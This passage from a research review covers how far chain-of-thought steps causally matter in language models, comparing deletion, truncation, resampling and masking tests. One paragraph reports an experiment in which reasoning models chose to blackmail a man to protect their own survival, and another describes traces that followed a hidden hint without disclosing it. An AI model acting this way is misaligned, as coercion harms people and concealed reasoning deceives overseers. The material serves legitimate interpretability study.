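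Dots also have a theoretical limit. Because every dot is the same, the model can't use one to record an intermediate result and process it again from the first layer. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) shows that a transformer with a polynomial number of dots can still solve only problems in TC⁰, the class it can solve without a trace. The idealised transformers it studies can solve parity (whether a string has an odd or even number of ones) with a written trace proportional to the length of the string, but the number of dots they need grows faster than any polynomial.

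### Disturbing a trace while the model is writing it

If a model uses the meaning of its trace, false statements in the trace should affect what it does next. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026), von Recum, Girrbach and Akata altered the traces of nine reasoning models. They chose 600 competition problems that every model had solved and cut each trace at five points, from 10% to 90% of its length. They then changed the text and let the same model continue eight times. A model counted as robust on a problem if at least five of the eight continuations were correct.

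Most models were robust on nearly every problem, whatever the disturbance. Early disturbances did more harm than late ones. The smallest model, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, was the least robust. When the disturbance came 30% of the way through the trace, it was robust on 65.3% of problems, compared with 94.0% for R1-Distill-Llama-8B and 99.3% for QwQ-32B. Some of the small model's failures may be unrelated to the disturbance, because a model that has solved a problem once can still fail on another attempt.

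Recovery often took extra text. The table gives the median change in trace length across the nine models, not counting the inserted text.

| Disturbance | Change in length |
|---|---|
| Correct step written by another model | +6% |
| Wrong step written by another model | +16% |
| False mathematical fact | +20% |
| Random characters inserted into a step | +18% |
| Opening of an unrelated trace | +35% |
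| Paragraph from Wikipedia | +158% |
| Paraphrase of the whole trace so far | −37% |

Paraphrasing reduced accuracy more consistently than any other change, even though it preserved the content of the steps. This seems to support the view that meaning matters less than form, but the paraphrases also removed expressions of doubt such as "let me check", which can lead the model to check something. These expressions normally made up about 15% of sentences, but only about 8% of those the models wrote after a paraphrase.

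In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) gave 13 models the opening of a GSM8K solution they had not written and asked them to finish it. The study used 100 problems for each kind of disturbance.

| Disturbance | Average accuracy, intact opening | Average accuracy, disturbed opening |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic error | 96.4% | 78.4% |
| Change of units | 94.8% | 86.2% |
| False equation credited to the problem's author | 96.4% | 93.5% |
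| Missing steps | 95.2% | 93.0% |
| Irrelevant extra statements | 97.8% | 97.4% |

Arithmetic errors hurt small models most. Accuracy fell from 80% to 22% for Ministral 3B and from 95% to 39% for Gemma 3 4B. It fell only from 99% to 92% for GPT-5.2, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no loss. The figures for units are less reliable because some questions don't specify the unit for the answer.

In one problem, the altered solution gave 42 + 14 as 54 buttons, and the next step was to halve the total. GPT-4o-mini answered 27, half the false total, instead of 28. Errors like this are good evidence that a model is using the numbers as written.

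### Two readings of a recovery

A correct answer after an inserted error is harder to interpret. As with Zhao and colleagues' altered steps, the model may have ignored the error, which would mean the text has little influence, or it may have used the text closely enough to notice and repair the error.

What the model writes next can help distinguish the two readings. In another of Aravindan and Kejriwal's problems, the altered solution gave 40 − 7 as 89. Gemini 3 Flash used 33 and wrote that the solution contained a typo, which fits the second reading. Mistral Large also used 33 without mentioning the 89, but it began by proposing to review the solution for mistakes. It hadn't done that when the solution was intact, so it had probably detected a problem.

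Von Recum and colleagues inserted correct and wrong steps into the reasoning of nine models. The same outside model wrote both kinds of step, so they should be similar in style. Eight of the nine models added more text after a wrong step than after a correct one, which suggests that the content of the steps affected what the models wrote next. Recovery from inserted random characters or a Wikipedia paragraph is weaker evidence, since a model could recognise those as out of place without following the argument.

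Repair also needs room. When Scalena and colleagues altered half the numbers before the commitment boundary and then forced an answer, most answers changed.

### Content against length

In *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, Wang and Reid (2026) tested whether longer traces help because of their length or their content. They sampled each of 25 models many times on the same questions, then paired shorter traces with others that followed the same plan but were at least 1.5 times as long. A language model judged whether the plans matched, with the numbers hidden.

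On MATH-500, the longer traces were 0.5 percentage points less accurate for 13 independently trained reasoning models and 1.9 points more accurate for DeepSeek's distilled models. For models without reasoning training, the difference was too small to distinguish from zero. Wang and Reid also labelled what the extra text did, and found that restating or elaborating on a step was no more common when the longer trace won than when it lost. In the DeepSeek models, checking a result or substituting it back into the problem was more common when the longer trace won.

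In a separate experiment, padding concise traces with fluent text that contained no reasoning changed accuracy by between −2.5 and +4.9 points across six models. Traces of similar length that explained the reasoning more fully were 2 to 25 points more accurate than the padded ones.

This doesn't contradict the results on dots, because dots helped models that otherwise had to answer immediately, while Wang and Reid's padded traces already contained the worked steps. Wang and Reid conclude that length alone can't explain why a trace helps, but they don't rule out some contribution from extra computation.

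Their results also don't rule out a private code, because a passage that reads as a check could help through something else it encodes. A better test is whether another model can use the text. A code like "add 10 to everything" would mislead a model that didn't use the code, but Chowdhury and Manocha found that cores from one model often led models from other families to the same answer. Those models may have copied a stated answer or reached it without the core, but copying would work only if the stated answer had its usual meaning.

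In *Trace as State*, Zou and Tang (2026) gave models their own earlier traces in a fresh run. In one task, the models answered questions about the predecessors of a node in a very long list of links. DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview got 29.2% exactly right on the first run. Accuracy rose to 43.0% when five of its earlier traces were placed after the list, and to 81.8% when they were placed before it. The same model wrote and read the traces, so this doesn't rule out a private code either. But the fresh run had none of the earlier hidden states, so the useful information must have been in the words themselves, and a row of identical dots could not have passed it on.

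## Why tests of necessity disagree about the same step

One test can show that a step is unnecessary and another that it was decisive, because researchers use "necessary" for several different things. Four kinds of test account for most of the results:

| Test | What researchers do | What they learn |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Remove the step, keep the rest and request the answer | Whether the remaining text still supports the answer |
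| Truncation | Cut the trace just before and just after the step, and force an answer each time | Whether the answer is available yet |
| Resampling | Go back to the point before the step and let the model continue afresh | Whether the model would have reached the answer anyway |
| Masking | Leave the step in the text but block later tokens' access to it | Whether later steps draw on it directly |

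The evidence for small subsets of steps comes mainly from deletion, and the evidence for early answers comes from truncation. Resampling and masking often give different results from both.

### Resampling one sentence

Bogdan and colleagues used ten MATH problems that R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a model with 14 billion parameters, solved between 25% and 75% of the time. They took one correct and one incorrect trace for each problem, or 20 traces in all. To measure the importance of a sentence S_i, they followed four stages:

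1. Keep the trace up to and including S_i, and sample 100 rollouts. Their final answers are A.
2. Cut the trace just before S_i and sample another 100 rollouts. Each one starts with a new sentence, T_i, and their final answers are A′.
3. From the second set, keep only the rollouts in which T_i differs in meaning from S_i.
4. Compare the two distributions of answers.

The result is the sentence's counterfactual importance:

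importance(S_i) = D_KL[ p(A′ | T_i ≉ S_i) ‖ p(A) ]

The sign ≉ means "not similar to". The researchers measure similarity by using a separate model to turn each sentence into a vector (a list of numbers) and computing the cosine similarity of the two vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. Two sentences count as different if their cosine similarity is below 0.8, the median for pairs of original and replacement sentences.

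The filter can change the result a lot. Suppose that 90% of rollouts that continue from a certain sentence end in "nineteen" and the rest end in "twenty". When the model starts again from just before that sentence, it writes much the same thing in 80 of 100 rollouts, and 72 of those end in "nineteen". In the other 20 it writes something different, and only 6 end in "nineteen". Without the filter, we compare 78% with 90%, and the divergence is about 0.06. The filter keeps only the 20 rollouts that differ, so we compare 30% with 90%, and the divergence rises to about 1.03.

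The second figure comes from only 20 rollouts. Bogdan and colleagues warn that the estimate becomes unreliable when fewer than about ten rollouts start differently from the original step. This is especially likely for calculations, because the model usually writes the same one again.

### Why plans and calculations change places

Bogdan and colleagues also measured importance on the same traces using forced answers, and found that calculations had the largest effect on the answer. Under resampling, average importance was highest for planning sentences and for sentences expressing uncertainty, including backtracking.

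The invented figures below show how this can happen. A model is heading for the wrong answer, 20, when it decides to try another method.

| Text so far | Forced answers that give 19 | Rollouts that end in 19 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the decision | 5% | 45% |
| After "Let me convert it to decimal instead" | 5% | 90% |
| After the conversion and "so 19 bits" | 97% | 92% |

The decision contains no result, so it doesn't help a model that has to answer immediately. But it starts a calculation that usually gives 19, and the rollouts include that calculation. Once the model has chosen the method, the calculation is predictable, so writing it out barely changes the rollouts' final answers.

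The full trace about 66666 follows this pattern. The share of rollouts that ended correctly fell steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12, then rose sharply at sentence 13, where the model began converting the number to decimal. Forced answers did not show this change.

The researchers found the same ranking of sentence types in R1-Distill-Llama-8B on the same ten problems. Both models learned from DeepSeek-R1's output, so the pattern may partly reflect R1's style.

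A calculation can still affect what the model writes next. Bogdan and colleagues measured the effect of one sentence on a later sentence F as the difference between two probabilities:

importance(S_i → F) = P(F appears, given S_i) − P(F appears, given a different sentence)

Here F "appears" in a rollout if the rollout contains a sentence with a similarity to F above 0.8. In one trace, the model counted how many more 4s than 8s a printer needs to number 488 pages. The sentence "So, the difference is 187 - 98 = 89" raised the probability of the comment "Wait, that seems quite a large difference" by 0.24. It also made several later checks more likely, but the model's final answer was still wrong.

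### When the model writes a removed step again

The filter checks only the first new sentence. If the model replaces a plan with a different sentence and then states the plan two sentences later, the rollout still counts as one without the plan. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, therefore resampled repeatedly, each time the content returned. They call the number of interventions needed to keep it out the sentence's resilience. Their revised measure, counterfactual++ importance, uses only rollouts in which nothing similar to S_i appears anywhere later:

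importance++(S_i) = D_KL[ p(A′ | T_j ≉ S_i for all j ≥ i) ‖ p(A) ]

The researchers tried it on a decision instead of a mathematics problem, using a test scenario in which four reasoning models could blackmail a man by threatening to expose his affair. They took 20 traces per model that ended in blackmail. The original measure gave fairly similar scores to all types of sentence, but with the revised measure, sentences that planned the blackmail stood out. Statements about the model's own survival scored only about 0.001 to 0.003 and were the easiest to remove, usually taking one to four interventions.

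Deletion would miss this kind of importance if the plan appeared several times in the finished trace, and resampling once would miss it if the model wrote the plan again. With the revised measure, the missing idea may not explain the whole difference in outcome, because rollouts that never return to an idea may differ in other ways from those that do.

Macar and colleagues also compared ways of inserting a new sentence, such as an expression of doubt. Sentences that were handwritten or taken from other traces usually had almost no effect on the final decision, while sentences that the model itself had produced when resampled at that point sometimes eliminated blackmail altogether. In the blackmail scenario, about a quarter of the handwritten or borrowed sentences had no visible effect on the surrounding text, compared with 11.4% of the model's own. When a model responds little to an edited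 step, such as one whose numbers were changed to compute the True-Thinking Score, the reason may therefore be partly that the edit is out of place.

### Masking attention to a sentence

A transformer uses attention to take in information from earlier tokens while it processes a later one. In a third experiment, Bogdan and colleagues blocked all attention to one sentence, in every layer, and ran the model over the rest of the trace as originally written. At each later token, they measured the KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without the block. They averaged the logarithms of these values over each later sentence. A higher average means blocking the earlier sentence changed the model's predictions for the later one more.

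In the 66666 trace, masking revealed several links that a reader would expect. The sentence that gave the decimal value, 419,430, affected the plan to verify it, which came 14 sentences later, and the confirmation 13 sentences after the plan. The decision to recheck the answer of 20 bits affected the sentence describing the conflict with 19.

Across the 20 traces, masking and resampling agreed only weakly on how much one sentence affects another. The Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings and is 1 when they are the same, averaged 0.20 and was positive in 19 of the traces. For sentences fewer than five apart, the average was 0.34.

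We don't expect the two rankings to match closely. Masking leaves the later text in place, so it detects only direct use of a sentence, while resampling lets the later text change and so also detects indirect effects. If sentence 10 leads to sentence 20 and sentence 20 leads to sentence 30, resampling sentence 10 can change sentence 30 even if the model never attends from 30 to 10. This would also explain why the two methods agree better when the sentences are close together. Some of the disagreement must be sampling noise, and some may arise because blocking a sentence puts the model in a situation that didn't occur in training.

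*Beyond Uniform Credit* (2026) masked each of 13,737 passages and measured how much this lowered the probability of the answer, rather than how it affected later sentences. Masking raised that probability for 3.5% of the passages. Chains of calculation were overrepresented among the critical passages by a factor of 11. This ranking resembles the one from forced answers more than the one from resampling, so the result depends on the outcome measured as well as the intervention.

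Some tests that change a single step find almost no effect. Nikankin and colleagues tried deleting one step, replacing it with repetitions of "Let me think...", and replacing its hidden states with averages taken from other contexts. In the vast majority of cases, none of these changes affected whether the rest of the trace was enough to produce the correct answer. As with leave-one-out necessity, this can happen because other steps duplicate the one removed.

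### Potential curves

Resampling at many points in a trace gives a curve of the model's chances as it writes. Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, define the potential of a partial trace as the probability that the model reaches the correct answer from there:

pot(c_{<t}; x) = P(y = y*)

where x is the question, c_{<t} is the trace before token t, y is the answer that the model eventually gives and y* is the correct one. They estimate it as the share of 128 rollouts that end correctly. Unlike the KL divergence, the potential shows whether a step helped or hurt.

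They prove that, among traces that end correctly, the average potential never falls from one token to the next. To see why, let f be the potential now and f′ the potential after the next token. Averaged over everything the model might write next, f′ equals f. But tokens that lead to a higher potential are overrepresented among correct traces, in proportion to f′. The average over correct traces is therefore

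E[f′ | correct] = E[f′²] / f = f + Var(f′) / f

and a variance can't be negative. For example, suppose that f is 0.5 and the model is equally likely to write "even", which raises the potential to 0.8, or "odd", which lowers it to 0.2. Four fifths of the correct traces will contain "even". Their average potential after this token is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

Bachmann and colleagues interpret the rise as the accumulation of evidence. But the proof assumes only that the traces ended correctly, so it would also apply to a model that guessed at random between branches. The average potential of traces that end wrongly must fall for the same reason. We can still learn something about the reasoning from how large the changes are and where they occur.

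The researchers measured this in correct traces on AIME 2024, leaving out problems that a model always solved. They divided each trace into 20 parts and counted four patterns:

- Insight: the potential rises by more than 40 percentage points from one part to the next, excluding the end of the trace.
- Late guess: the potential is still below 5% just before the last part.
- Tangent: the potential falls by at least 30 points, possibly over several parts.
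- Steady progress: the potential never falls by more than 10 points from one part to the next.

| Model | Insight | Late guess | Tangent | Steady progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 40% | 20% | 5% | 45% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62% | 14% | 9.5% | 42% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46% | 6% | 33% | 15% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 37% | 5% | 40% | 17% |
| Qwen3-0.6B (reasoning) | 55% | 10% | 41% | 15% |
| Qwen3-32B (reasoning) | 36% | 0% | 18% | 36% |

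Many correct traces depend on one or two sharp gains. Bachmann and colleagues also conclude that reasoning models go on more tangents, but Qwen3-32B had fewer than either Llama model. The figures for steady progress are probably too low. If a trace's true potential stayed at 50% throughout, sampling error alone would, more often than not, produce an apparent drop of more than 10 points somewhere. That error is much too small to explain the insights and tangents.

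An "insight" in this sense can be an easy step. In one trace from Qwen2.5-7B, the potential rose at the step that identified the problem's symmetry and at the step that found the root of a cubic equation. It rose sharply again at some simple arithmetic that this model often got wrong. The "late guess" category also covers more than guesses. Qwen3-0.6B once answered 80 without deriving it from anything in its trace, but a trace with a genuine discovery in its last part would show the same curve.

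### Advantage

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measure the importance of a step as its advantage, a term from reinforcement learning:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

A step's advantage is Q(s, a) − V(s), where s is the question and the trace so far, and a is the next step. V(s) is the probability that the model reaches a chosen answer from s, and Q(s, a) is that probability after the model adds a. If 52% of rollouts started just before a step reach the answer, and 94% of those started just after it do, the step's advantage is 0.42. A step that makes the answer less likely has a negative advantage.

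When the chosen answer is the correct one, the advantage is the change in potential. Du and colleagues mostly use the answer that the original trace gave, right or wrong, and call the result self-advantage. Neither version measures changes among the other answers. If a step moves half the rollouts from one wrong answer to another, the KL divergence is high, but the advantage toward the correct answer is zero.

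The researchers generated ten responses to each of 180 mathematics problems with three Qwen3 models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. These models have a thinking mode, in which they write a long trace before the response. The researchers turned it off for most experiments, but they also ran the smallest model with thinking on, using AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and GSM8K. They counted each paragraph as one step and sampled 50 rollouts after every step.

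### Finding the steps that matter

With 50 rollouts on each side of a step, chance can hide a change in probability of up to about 28 percentage points in the hardest cases. Du and colleagues wanted to find changes of just over 10 points, so they used changepoint detection, which pools the rollouts from neighbouring steps. The method assumes that the probability stays level between jumps.

A program first looks for the best way to divide the trace into level segments. If K of the N rollouts in a segment reach the answer, the segment's cost is

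C = −[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)], where p = K/N

A lower cost means that one fixed probability describes the segment better. Extra segments never raise the total cost, so the program adds a penalty, usually about 6, for each boundary. It adds a boundary only where that lowers the cost by more than the penalty.

Suppose the true probability jumps from 40% to 60%. With one set of 50 rollouts on each side, giving 20 and 30 successes, a cut would improve the log-likelihood by about 2.0, which isn't enough for the program to make one. With ten sets on each side, giving 200 and 300 successes out of 500, the improvement would be about 20, so the program cuts there.

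Du and colleagues also require that the jump have at least a 95% probability of exceeding 10 points and that the data locate it at exactly one step. They call the steps that pass "consequential."

To check the method, they split the rollouts randomly into two halves. Of the steps selected using one half, 97–99% also met the criterion in the other half, compared with only 10–36% when they tested each step separately, without pooling. *Forking Fast* (2026) describes similar curves, smooth except at a few turning points, and reports that pooling finds those points equally well with about a quarter of the samples.

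About 2% of the 1.7-billion-parameter model's steps were consequential with thinking off, compared with about 0.5% with thinking on, when the traces were much longer. These figures count only steps that caused sharp, lasting changes, so they leave out some influence. In simulations, the method found 96% of 30-point jumps but only about half of 15-point ones. When a simulated probability rose evenly over five steps, the method still labelled a step as consequential in 81% of cases, though no single step was responsible. Up to 13% of the thinking traces showed signs of such a rise.

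The ranking of step types didn't entirely match Bogdan and colleagues' ranking. With thinking on, calculations and expressions of uncertainty were most often consequential in correct traces. A paragraph can contain both a plan and the calculation that follows, which may raise the figure for calculations. A small model also gets more of its calculations wrong, so a correct calculation is less predictable.

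### A multiplication that the model always gets right

Suppose a model has to multiply two four-digit numbers partway through a problem. It writes the correct product 99% of the time and then reaches the right final answer in 95% of rollouts. When it gets the product wrong, it reaches the right answer in only 5%. Before the multiplication, its chance of success is

V = 0.99 × 0.95 + 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.941

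After the correct product, the chance of success is 0.95, so the step has an advantage of only 0.009. But the final answer depends heavily on the product, because a wrong one lowers the chance of success by 90 percentage points.

Du and colleagues prove a formula that connects these two numbers. The leave-one-out advantage compares the step with everything else the model might have written at that point:

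A_LOO(s, a) = A(s, a) / (1 − π(a | s))

where π(a | s) is the probability that the model writes step a. Here it gives 0.009 / 0.01 = 0.9. As the model becomes more reliable, the ordinary advantage approaches zero, but the leave-one-out advantage can stay at 0.9. If the model always writes the correct product, no rollouts without it exist, and resampling can't measure how much the answer depends on it.

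Du et al. and Bachmann et al. both recognise this limit. Du et al. give the example of a logical expression that a strong model always evaluates correctly. Every step of the working is required but has zero advantage. They don't consider this a flaw, because advantage measures whether a step changed the model's chance of answering correctly, and these steps didn't.

A low advantage therefore doesn't mean that the model could skip the step. Training a model to leave out every step with zero advantage might remove the multiplications that it does reliably, but only when it writes them down. Conversely, the sentence "Wait, leading zeros do not count" may have a large advantage when the model writes it, but deleting it from the finished trace may do no harm, because the correction it led to is still there.

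### Traces that are likely to succeed from the start

Du and colleagues also sorted traces by how the probability of a correct answer changed along the trace. They called a step "high" if at least 32 of its 50 rollouts were correct, which was enough to be confident that more than half of all continuations would be. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model, the share of traces that were high at every step rose from 24% with thinking off to 61% with thinking on. With thinking off, the share rose from 25% for the smallest model to 39% for the largest. Traces that were never high became correspondingly rarer, while traces that recovered partway through didn't become much more common.

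They conclude that thinking and scale help mainly because the model has effectively solved more problems before it begins to respond. The 61% shows that success was likely, but it doesn't establish that the answer was already available, because each rollout from the first step of a thinking trace includes the rest of the thinking. A model that needs 300 steps for a problem but always completes them would have a high success rate at every step, even if the answer wasn't available at the start.

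To separate these, researchers would need to force the model to answer at the same points. Datta and colleagues' truncation results suggest that, at least on numeric problems, success often depends on the text that follows. The 61% may be somewhat too high, because Du and colleagues left out thinking traces of more than 600 steps, which were 19% of the total and probably came from harder problems.

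By contrast, few of the traces that ended in a wrong answer were headed for it from the start, only 1–3% with thinking off and 12.4% with thinking on. With thinking on, the model moved toward the wrong answer gradually in 59% of these traces and in one step in 24%.

A count of consequential steps can miss text that influences the answer gradually. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint that a professor favored a wrong option. They picked traces that followed the hint without mentioning it, then copied longer and longer openings of these traces into a prompt without the hint. The share of rollouts that gave the hinted answer usually rose gradually, with no single decisive sentence. Du and colleagues left a similar hint in the prompt, in questions about whether a person had behaved badly. Only 15% of the traces had a consequential step, compared with 58% without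 the hint. A hint in the prompt can settle the answer by itself and leave the text nothing to add, even though the same kind of text can push a model toward the answer when the hint is absent. The advantage of a step therefore depends on the prompt as well as on its wording.

### Comparing a partial trace with a fresh start

The whole opening of a trace can also be unnecessary in the sense that the model could have succeeded by starting over. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, points out that truncation and resampling don't test this. If rollouts are limited to 1,024 tokens, the success rate may jump at some point only because the remaining work now fits within the limit.

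Bulut therefore compared each partial trace of t tokens, continued for up to B more, with a new attempt that could use t + B tokens:

adv(t) = p(t; B) − R(t + B)

where p is the success rate from the partial trace and R is the success rate from scratch. The experiment covered 89 MATH problems and two small models, Gemma-4 E4B and Ministral-3 3B, for 178 pairings. In only one did the partial trace pass a strict test: it had to succeed at least 75% of the time, beat a fresh attempt by at least 50 points, and lead to an answer that a new attempt of 4,096 tokens couldn't reliably reach.

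The total of 178 pairings makes the result look stronger than it is. In 84 of them, the model never reached the required success rate, and in 43 it reached that rate within the first 16 tokens, so most pairings had little chance of showing a valuable partial trace. In nine cases where the budgets matched exactly, continuing a partial trace always beat starting again, by a median of 31 points, but a fresh attempt usually caught up when given a larger budget. For these small models, then, a partial trace mostly saved tokens and seldom led to an answer that the model couldn't reach by starting again. This doesn't show which steps in the trace the model needed, because a fresh attempt may need similar ones.

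### Four steps under four tests

The table applies the four tests to steps from the trace about the binary length of 66666. Its entries come from reasoning, not measurement, and the truncation figures are the invented ones used earlier. For deletion, we remove one step at a time and set aside step 9, which states the final answer.

| Step | Deletion | Truncation | Resampling | Masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
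| 3. "5 × 4 = 20" | No harm, since neither correct derivation uses it | Chance of 19 falls from 20% to 5% | Almost no effect, since a model that has just written "so multiply" will nearly always write this | Some effect, since step 4 responds to the 20 |
| 4. "Wait, leading zeros do not count" | Little harm, since step 5 still gives three bits | Chance of 19 rises from 5% to 35%, but the forced answer is still 20 | Large effect, since the model might otherwise have accepted 20 | Large effect on step 5, which applies the point about zeros |
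| 6. "3 + 16 = 19" | Little harm, since step 8 also gives 19 | Chance of 19 rises from 88% to 97% | Almost no effect, since the sum is predictable after step 5 | Some effect on step 7, which begins a check of the 19 |
| 8. "… so 19 bits" | Little harm, since step 6 also gives 19 | Chance of 19 rises from 97% to 99% | Almost no effect, since nearly all rollouts already end in 19 | Little effect on step 9, which can take 19 from step 6 |

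The tests disagree most clearly about step 4. It turned the model away from a wrong answer, but someone who already has steps 5 and 6 doesn't need it. Step 6 is predictable, like the product in the multiplication example, but the trace has a second derivation that can replace step 6 and may have nothing that can replace the product.

Deletion supports the claim that a few steps are enough to reproduce an answer. It doesn't support the stronger claim that the model needed only those steps to find it, because deletion would treat step 4 as removable. The small share of consequential steps doesn't support that claim either, because a trace with only those steps would contain the "Wait" but might omit the calculations.

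Truncation tests support the claim that answers often settle early, and resampling tests partly support it. Bogdan and colleagues stopped analyzing each trace at the point where more than 98% of rollouts gave the same answer. But rollouts can agree long before the model can answer without further reasoning, as in the multiplication example, so only forcing the model to answer shows whether it can stop there.

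Resampling gives the best support for the view that exploring and checking produce the answer, since some plans and changes of direction alter the model's final answer. But it supports only a limited version of that view, because most steps, including most checks, don't have a large effect on it, and a change of direction can also lead away from the correct answer.

Masking a sentence changes the model's predictions for later sentences that, to a reader, refer back to it. This is evidence against the strongest version of the view that the text is irrelevant. It can't show that the model uses the sentence's ordinary meaning, since masking would also disrupt a private code. Transfer between models is better evidence. Bachmann and colleagues gave Qwen3-0.6B the first 20% of traces written by a larger Qwen model or by GPT-OSS-20B, which belongs to a different family. In both cases it solved problems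 it had previously failed, although the larger Qwen model's traces helped more. So at least some of the useful content is not in a code private to one family.

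## Whether a step's importance shows in its text or in the model's activations

In one trace that Du and colleagues studied, a model working on a geometry problem checked twice for a mistake, first in how it had set up the problem and later in "the coordinate assignment for point A". Both checks begin with "Alternatively, maybe" and read as routine. The first didn't change the model's chance of reaching its final answer, which was correct. The second uncovered a wrong sign and raised that chance from about 52% to 94%.

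Revealing this difference took dozens of rollouts at every step. People could find the decisive steps with much less computation if importance showed in a step's wording or in the model's activations, the hidden states and other numbers that the model computes as it processes text.

### Predicting importance from the text

Du and colleagues tested whether language models can find consequential steps, those with an advantage of more than 10 percentage points in either direction. They used four Qwen models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters as judges. Each judge received the question, the correct answer, the full response and one step from it, and rated the step's advantage from −1 to 1.

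The researchers also trained the same four models as critics, using measured results from five mathematics benchmarks. A critic estimates the chance of the final answer after each step, and the advantage is the difference between neighbouring estimates. The researchers tested judges and critics on a held-out fifth of this data and on a sixth benchmark, AMC23. The main results are for traces from Qwen3-1.7B with thinking off.

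Only about 2% of the steps were consequential, so a judge that called every step unimportant would be right about 98% of the time. The researchers therefore measured the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged steps that are consequential, and recall is the share of consequential steps that are flagged. The curve shows how precision changes as a judge flags more steps, starting with those it rates most important.

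Suppose a trace has ten steps, two of them consequential, and a judge ranks those two first and fourth. Precision is 1/1 at the first rank and 2/4 at the fourth. The average, 0.75, is a standard estimate of the area under the precision-recall curve. A perfect ranking scores 1, while a random ranking of a large collection scores about the share of consequential steps, or 0.02 here.

Even a perfect judge would score below 1, because the labels come from a limited number of rollouts and contain some errors. To estimate a realistic maximum, called the noise ceiling, the researchers split the rollouts in half and ranked the steps by the advantage measured in one half. This ranking scored about 0.6 against labels from the other half. The largest critics' top picks slightly exceeded a ceiling of this kind on traces from Qwen3-8B, so the ceiling isn't a strict limit.

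The best judge, Qwen3.6-27B, scored 0.065 on the held-out data, about one-ninth of the ceiling. On AMC23 it scored 0.080, about one-sixth of the ceiling for that set. The critics did better, especially on traces that ended in a wrong answer. The ranges below cover all four critics and both test sets.

| Final answer | Measure | Critics | Noise ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Precision-recall area | 0.18–0.32 | About 0.6 |
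| Correct | Precision-recall area | 0.065–0.10 | 0.51–0.64 |
| Wrong | Precision in the top 0.5% of steps | 0.55–0.72 | 0.61–0.62 |
| Correct | Precision in the top 0.5% of steps | 0.08–0.29 | 0.56–0.72 |

The critics scored roughly half the ceiling on wrong answers but only 10–20% of it on correct ones. With thinking on, consequential steps were even rarer and the ceiling was about 0.3. Critics trained on those traces scored 0.037 to 0.066 on the held-out data, roughly 12–22% of the ceiling.

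Du and colleagues warn that the results on wrong answers may be better partly because some consequential steps are easy to find. In those traces, the step that states the final answer is often consequential, which suggests that the model sometimes invents a wrong answer at the end. A critic can find that step without following the argument.

Another of their results fits this explanation. When they measured each step's effect on the chance of the correct answer instead of the trace's final answer, the critics no longer did better, relative to chance, on traces with wrong answers. The two measures are the same for traces that end correctly, so the change must come from the traces with wrong answers, where stating the trace's own answer no longer counts as progress toward the target.

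Partly because larger critics were hardly better than small ones, the researchers suggest that the text of correct solutions contains little usable information about a step's importance. But the critics may also have had too few examples, since the Qwen3-1.7B traces contained only 2,425 consequential steps in total.

Any reader will probably struggle to judge a step's importance from its text, because the trace doesn't show what else the model might have written. As in the multiplication example, a step's advantage depends on how reliably the model gets that step right, which the words don't reveal.

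### Links in the text and links in the model

A reader might instead try to follow how one step leads to another. Lee and colleagues tested whether the links a reader would draw match the model's dependence on earlier steps. They calculated masking scores for pairs of steps in QwQ-32B's traces on AIME, then checked whether the pairs with high scores were also linked in their ReasoningFlow graphs.

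The masking scores predicted the links better than chance, but not significantly better than a baseline that links each step to the ones closest before it. Lee and colleagues conclude that the causal links inside the model don't reflect the structure of the text.

The nearest-step rule is harder to beat than it sounds because so many links are short. For the ReasoningFlow graph of the nine-step example, the rule links each of the 11 nodes only to the text immediately before it, counting the question as the text before step 1. Nine of these 11 links are correct, and they make up 9 of the graph's 21 links. The rule misses the longer, more interesting links, such as those from steps 1 and 2 to step 6.

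The comparison also depends on how accurate the graphs are, and language models drew the links much less reliably than people did. Some disagreements between the graphs and the masking results may therefore be labelling errors. Others may arise because the model can get the same information from more than one place, so blocking a step the reader sees as a premise has little effect.

In their own trace about 66666, Bogdan and colleagues found several long-range masking effects that match the written argument. A few strong effects may follow the argument closely even if masking scores in general mostly reflect distance. But masking is a causal test of the model's predictions, so the weak overall match is a reason not to assume that a diagram of the text also describes the computation.

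### The model's comments on its own steps

The text is more informative about whether a step is correct. In the traces that Lee and colleagues labelled, steps with positive comments were correct far more often than steps with negative ones (78.1% against 45.6%). For traces on debatable statements, the researchers measured the quality of arguments using human ratings of similar arguments. Arguments that the model commented on positively tended to have higher ratings.

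The language model that judged the mathematics and science steps was given only earlier text, so it couldn't have copied the later comment. But when the researchers checked 153 of the errors it had flagged, 61.4% were clearly errors, 19.0% were partly errors and 19.6% were not errors.

The evidence is correlational. A hard problem may produce both more wrong steps and more expressions of doubt, even if the model can't detect which steps are wrong. Correctness also differs from importance, because the answer may depend on a wrong step and not on a correct one.

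Words of doubt are a poor guide to whether the model is still choosing between answers. Scalena and colleagues counted sentences with words such as "wait", "but" and "check" among their first three words, before and after the commitment boundary, where the forced answer settles. The rates were similar on both sides, with about 12% of Qwen3-14B's sentences beginning with "but", for example. Boppana and colleagues found more reconsidering in traces where the model was less certain, but they compared whole traces, so this doesn't show that a particular "wait" means the model is undecided.

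### Receiver heads

A model computes its activations from the question and the trace, so anyone who has the text and the model can recompute them. In that sense the activations contain no extra information, but they may hold information about importance in a form that is easier to use than the text.

Bogdan and colleagues looked for it in attention heads. Each layer of a transformer has several heads, and each head assigns its own weights to earlier tokens when the model processes a new one. R1-Distill-Qwen-14B has 1,920 heads. The researchers searched for those that concentrate on a few sentences:

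1. For each head, average the attention weights between the tokens of every pair of sentences.
2. Give each sentence a score, which is the average attention it receives from later sentences. Leave out the nearest ones, since heads often attend to recent text.
3. Calculate the kurtosis of the scores in each trace. Kurtosis is high when a few values are far from the rest.
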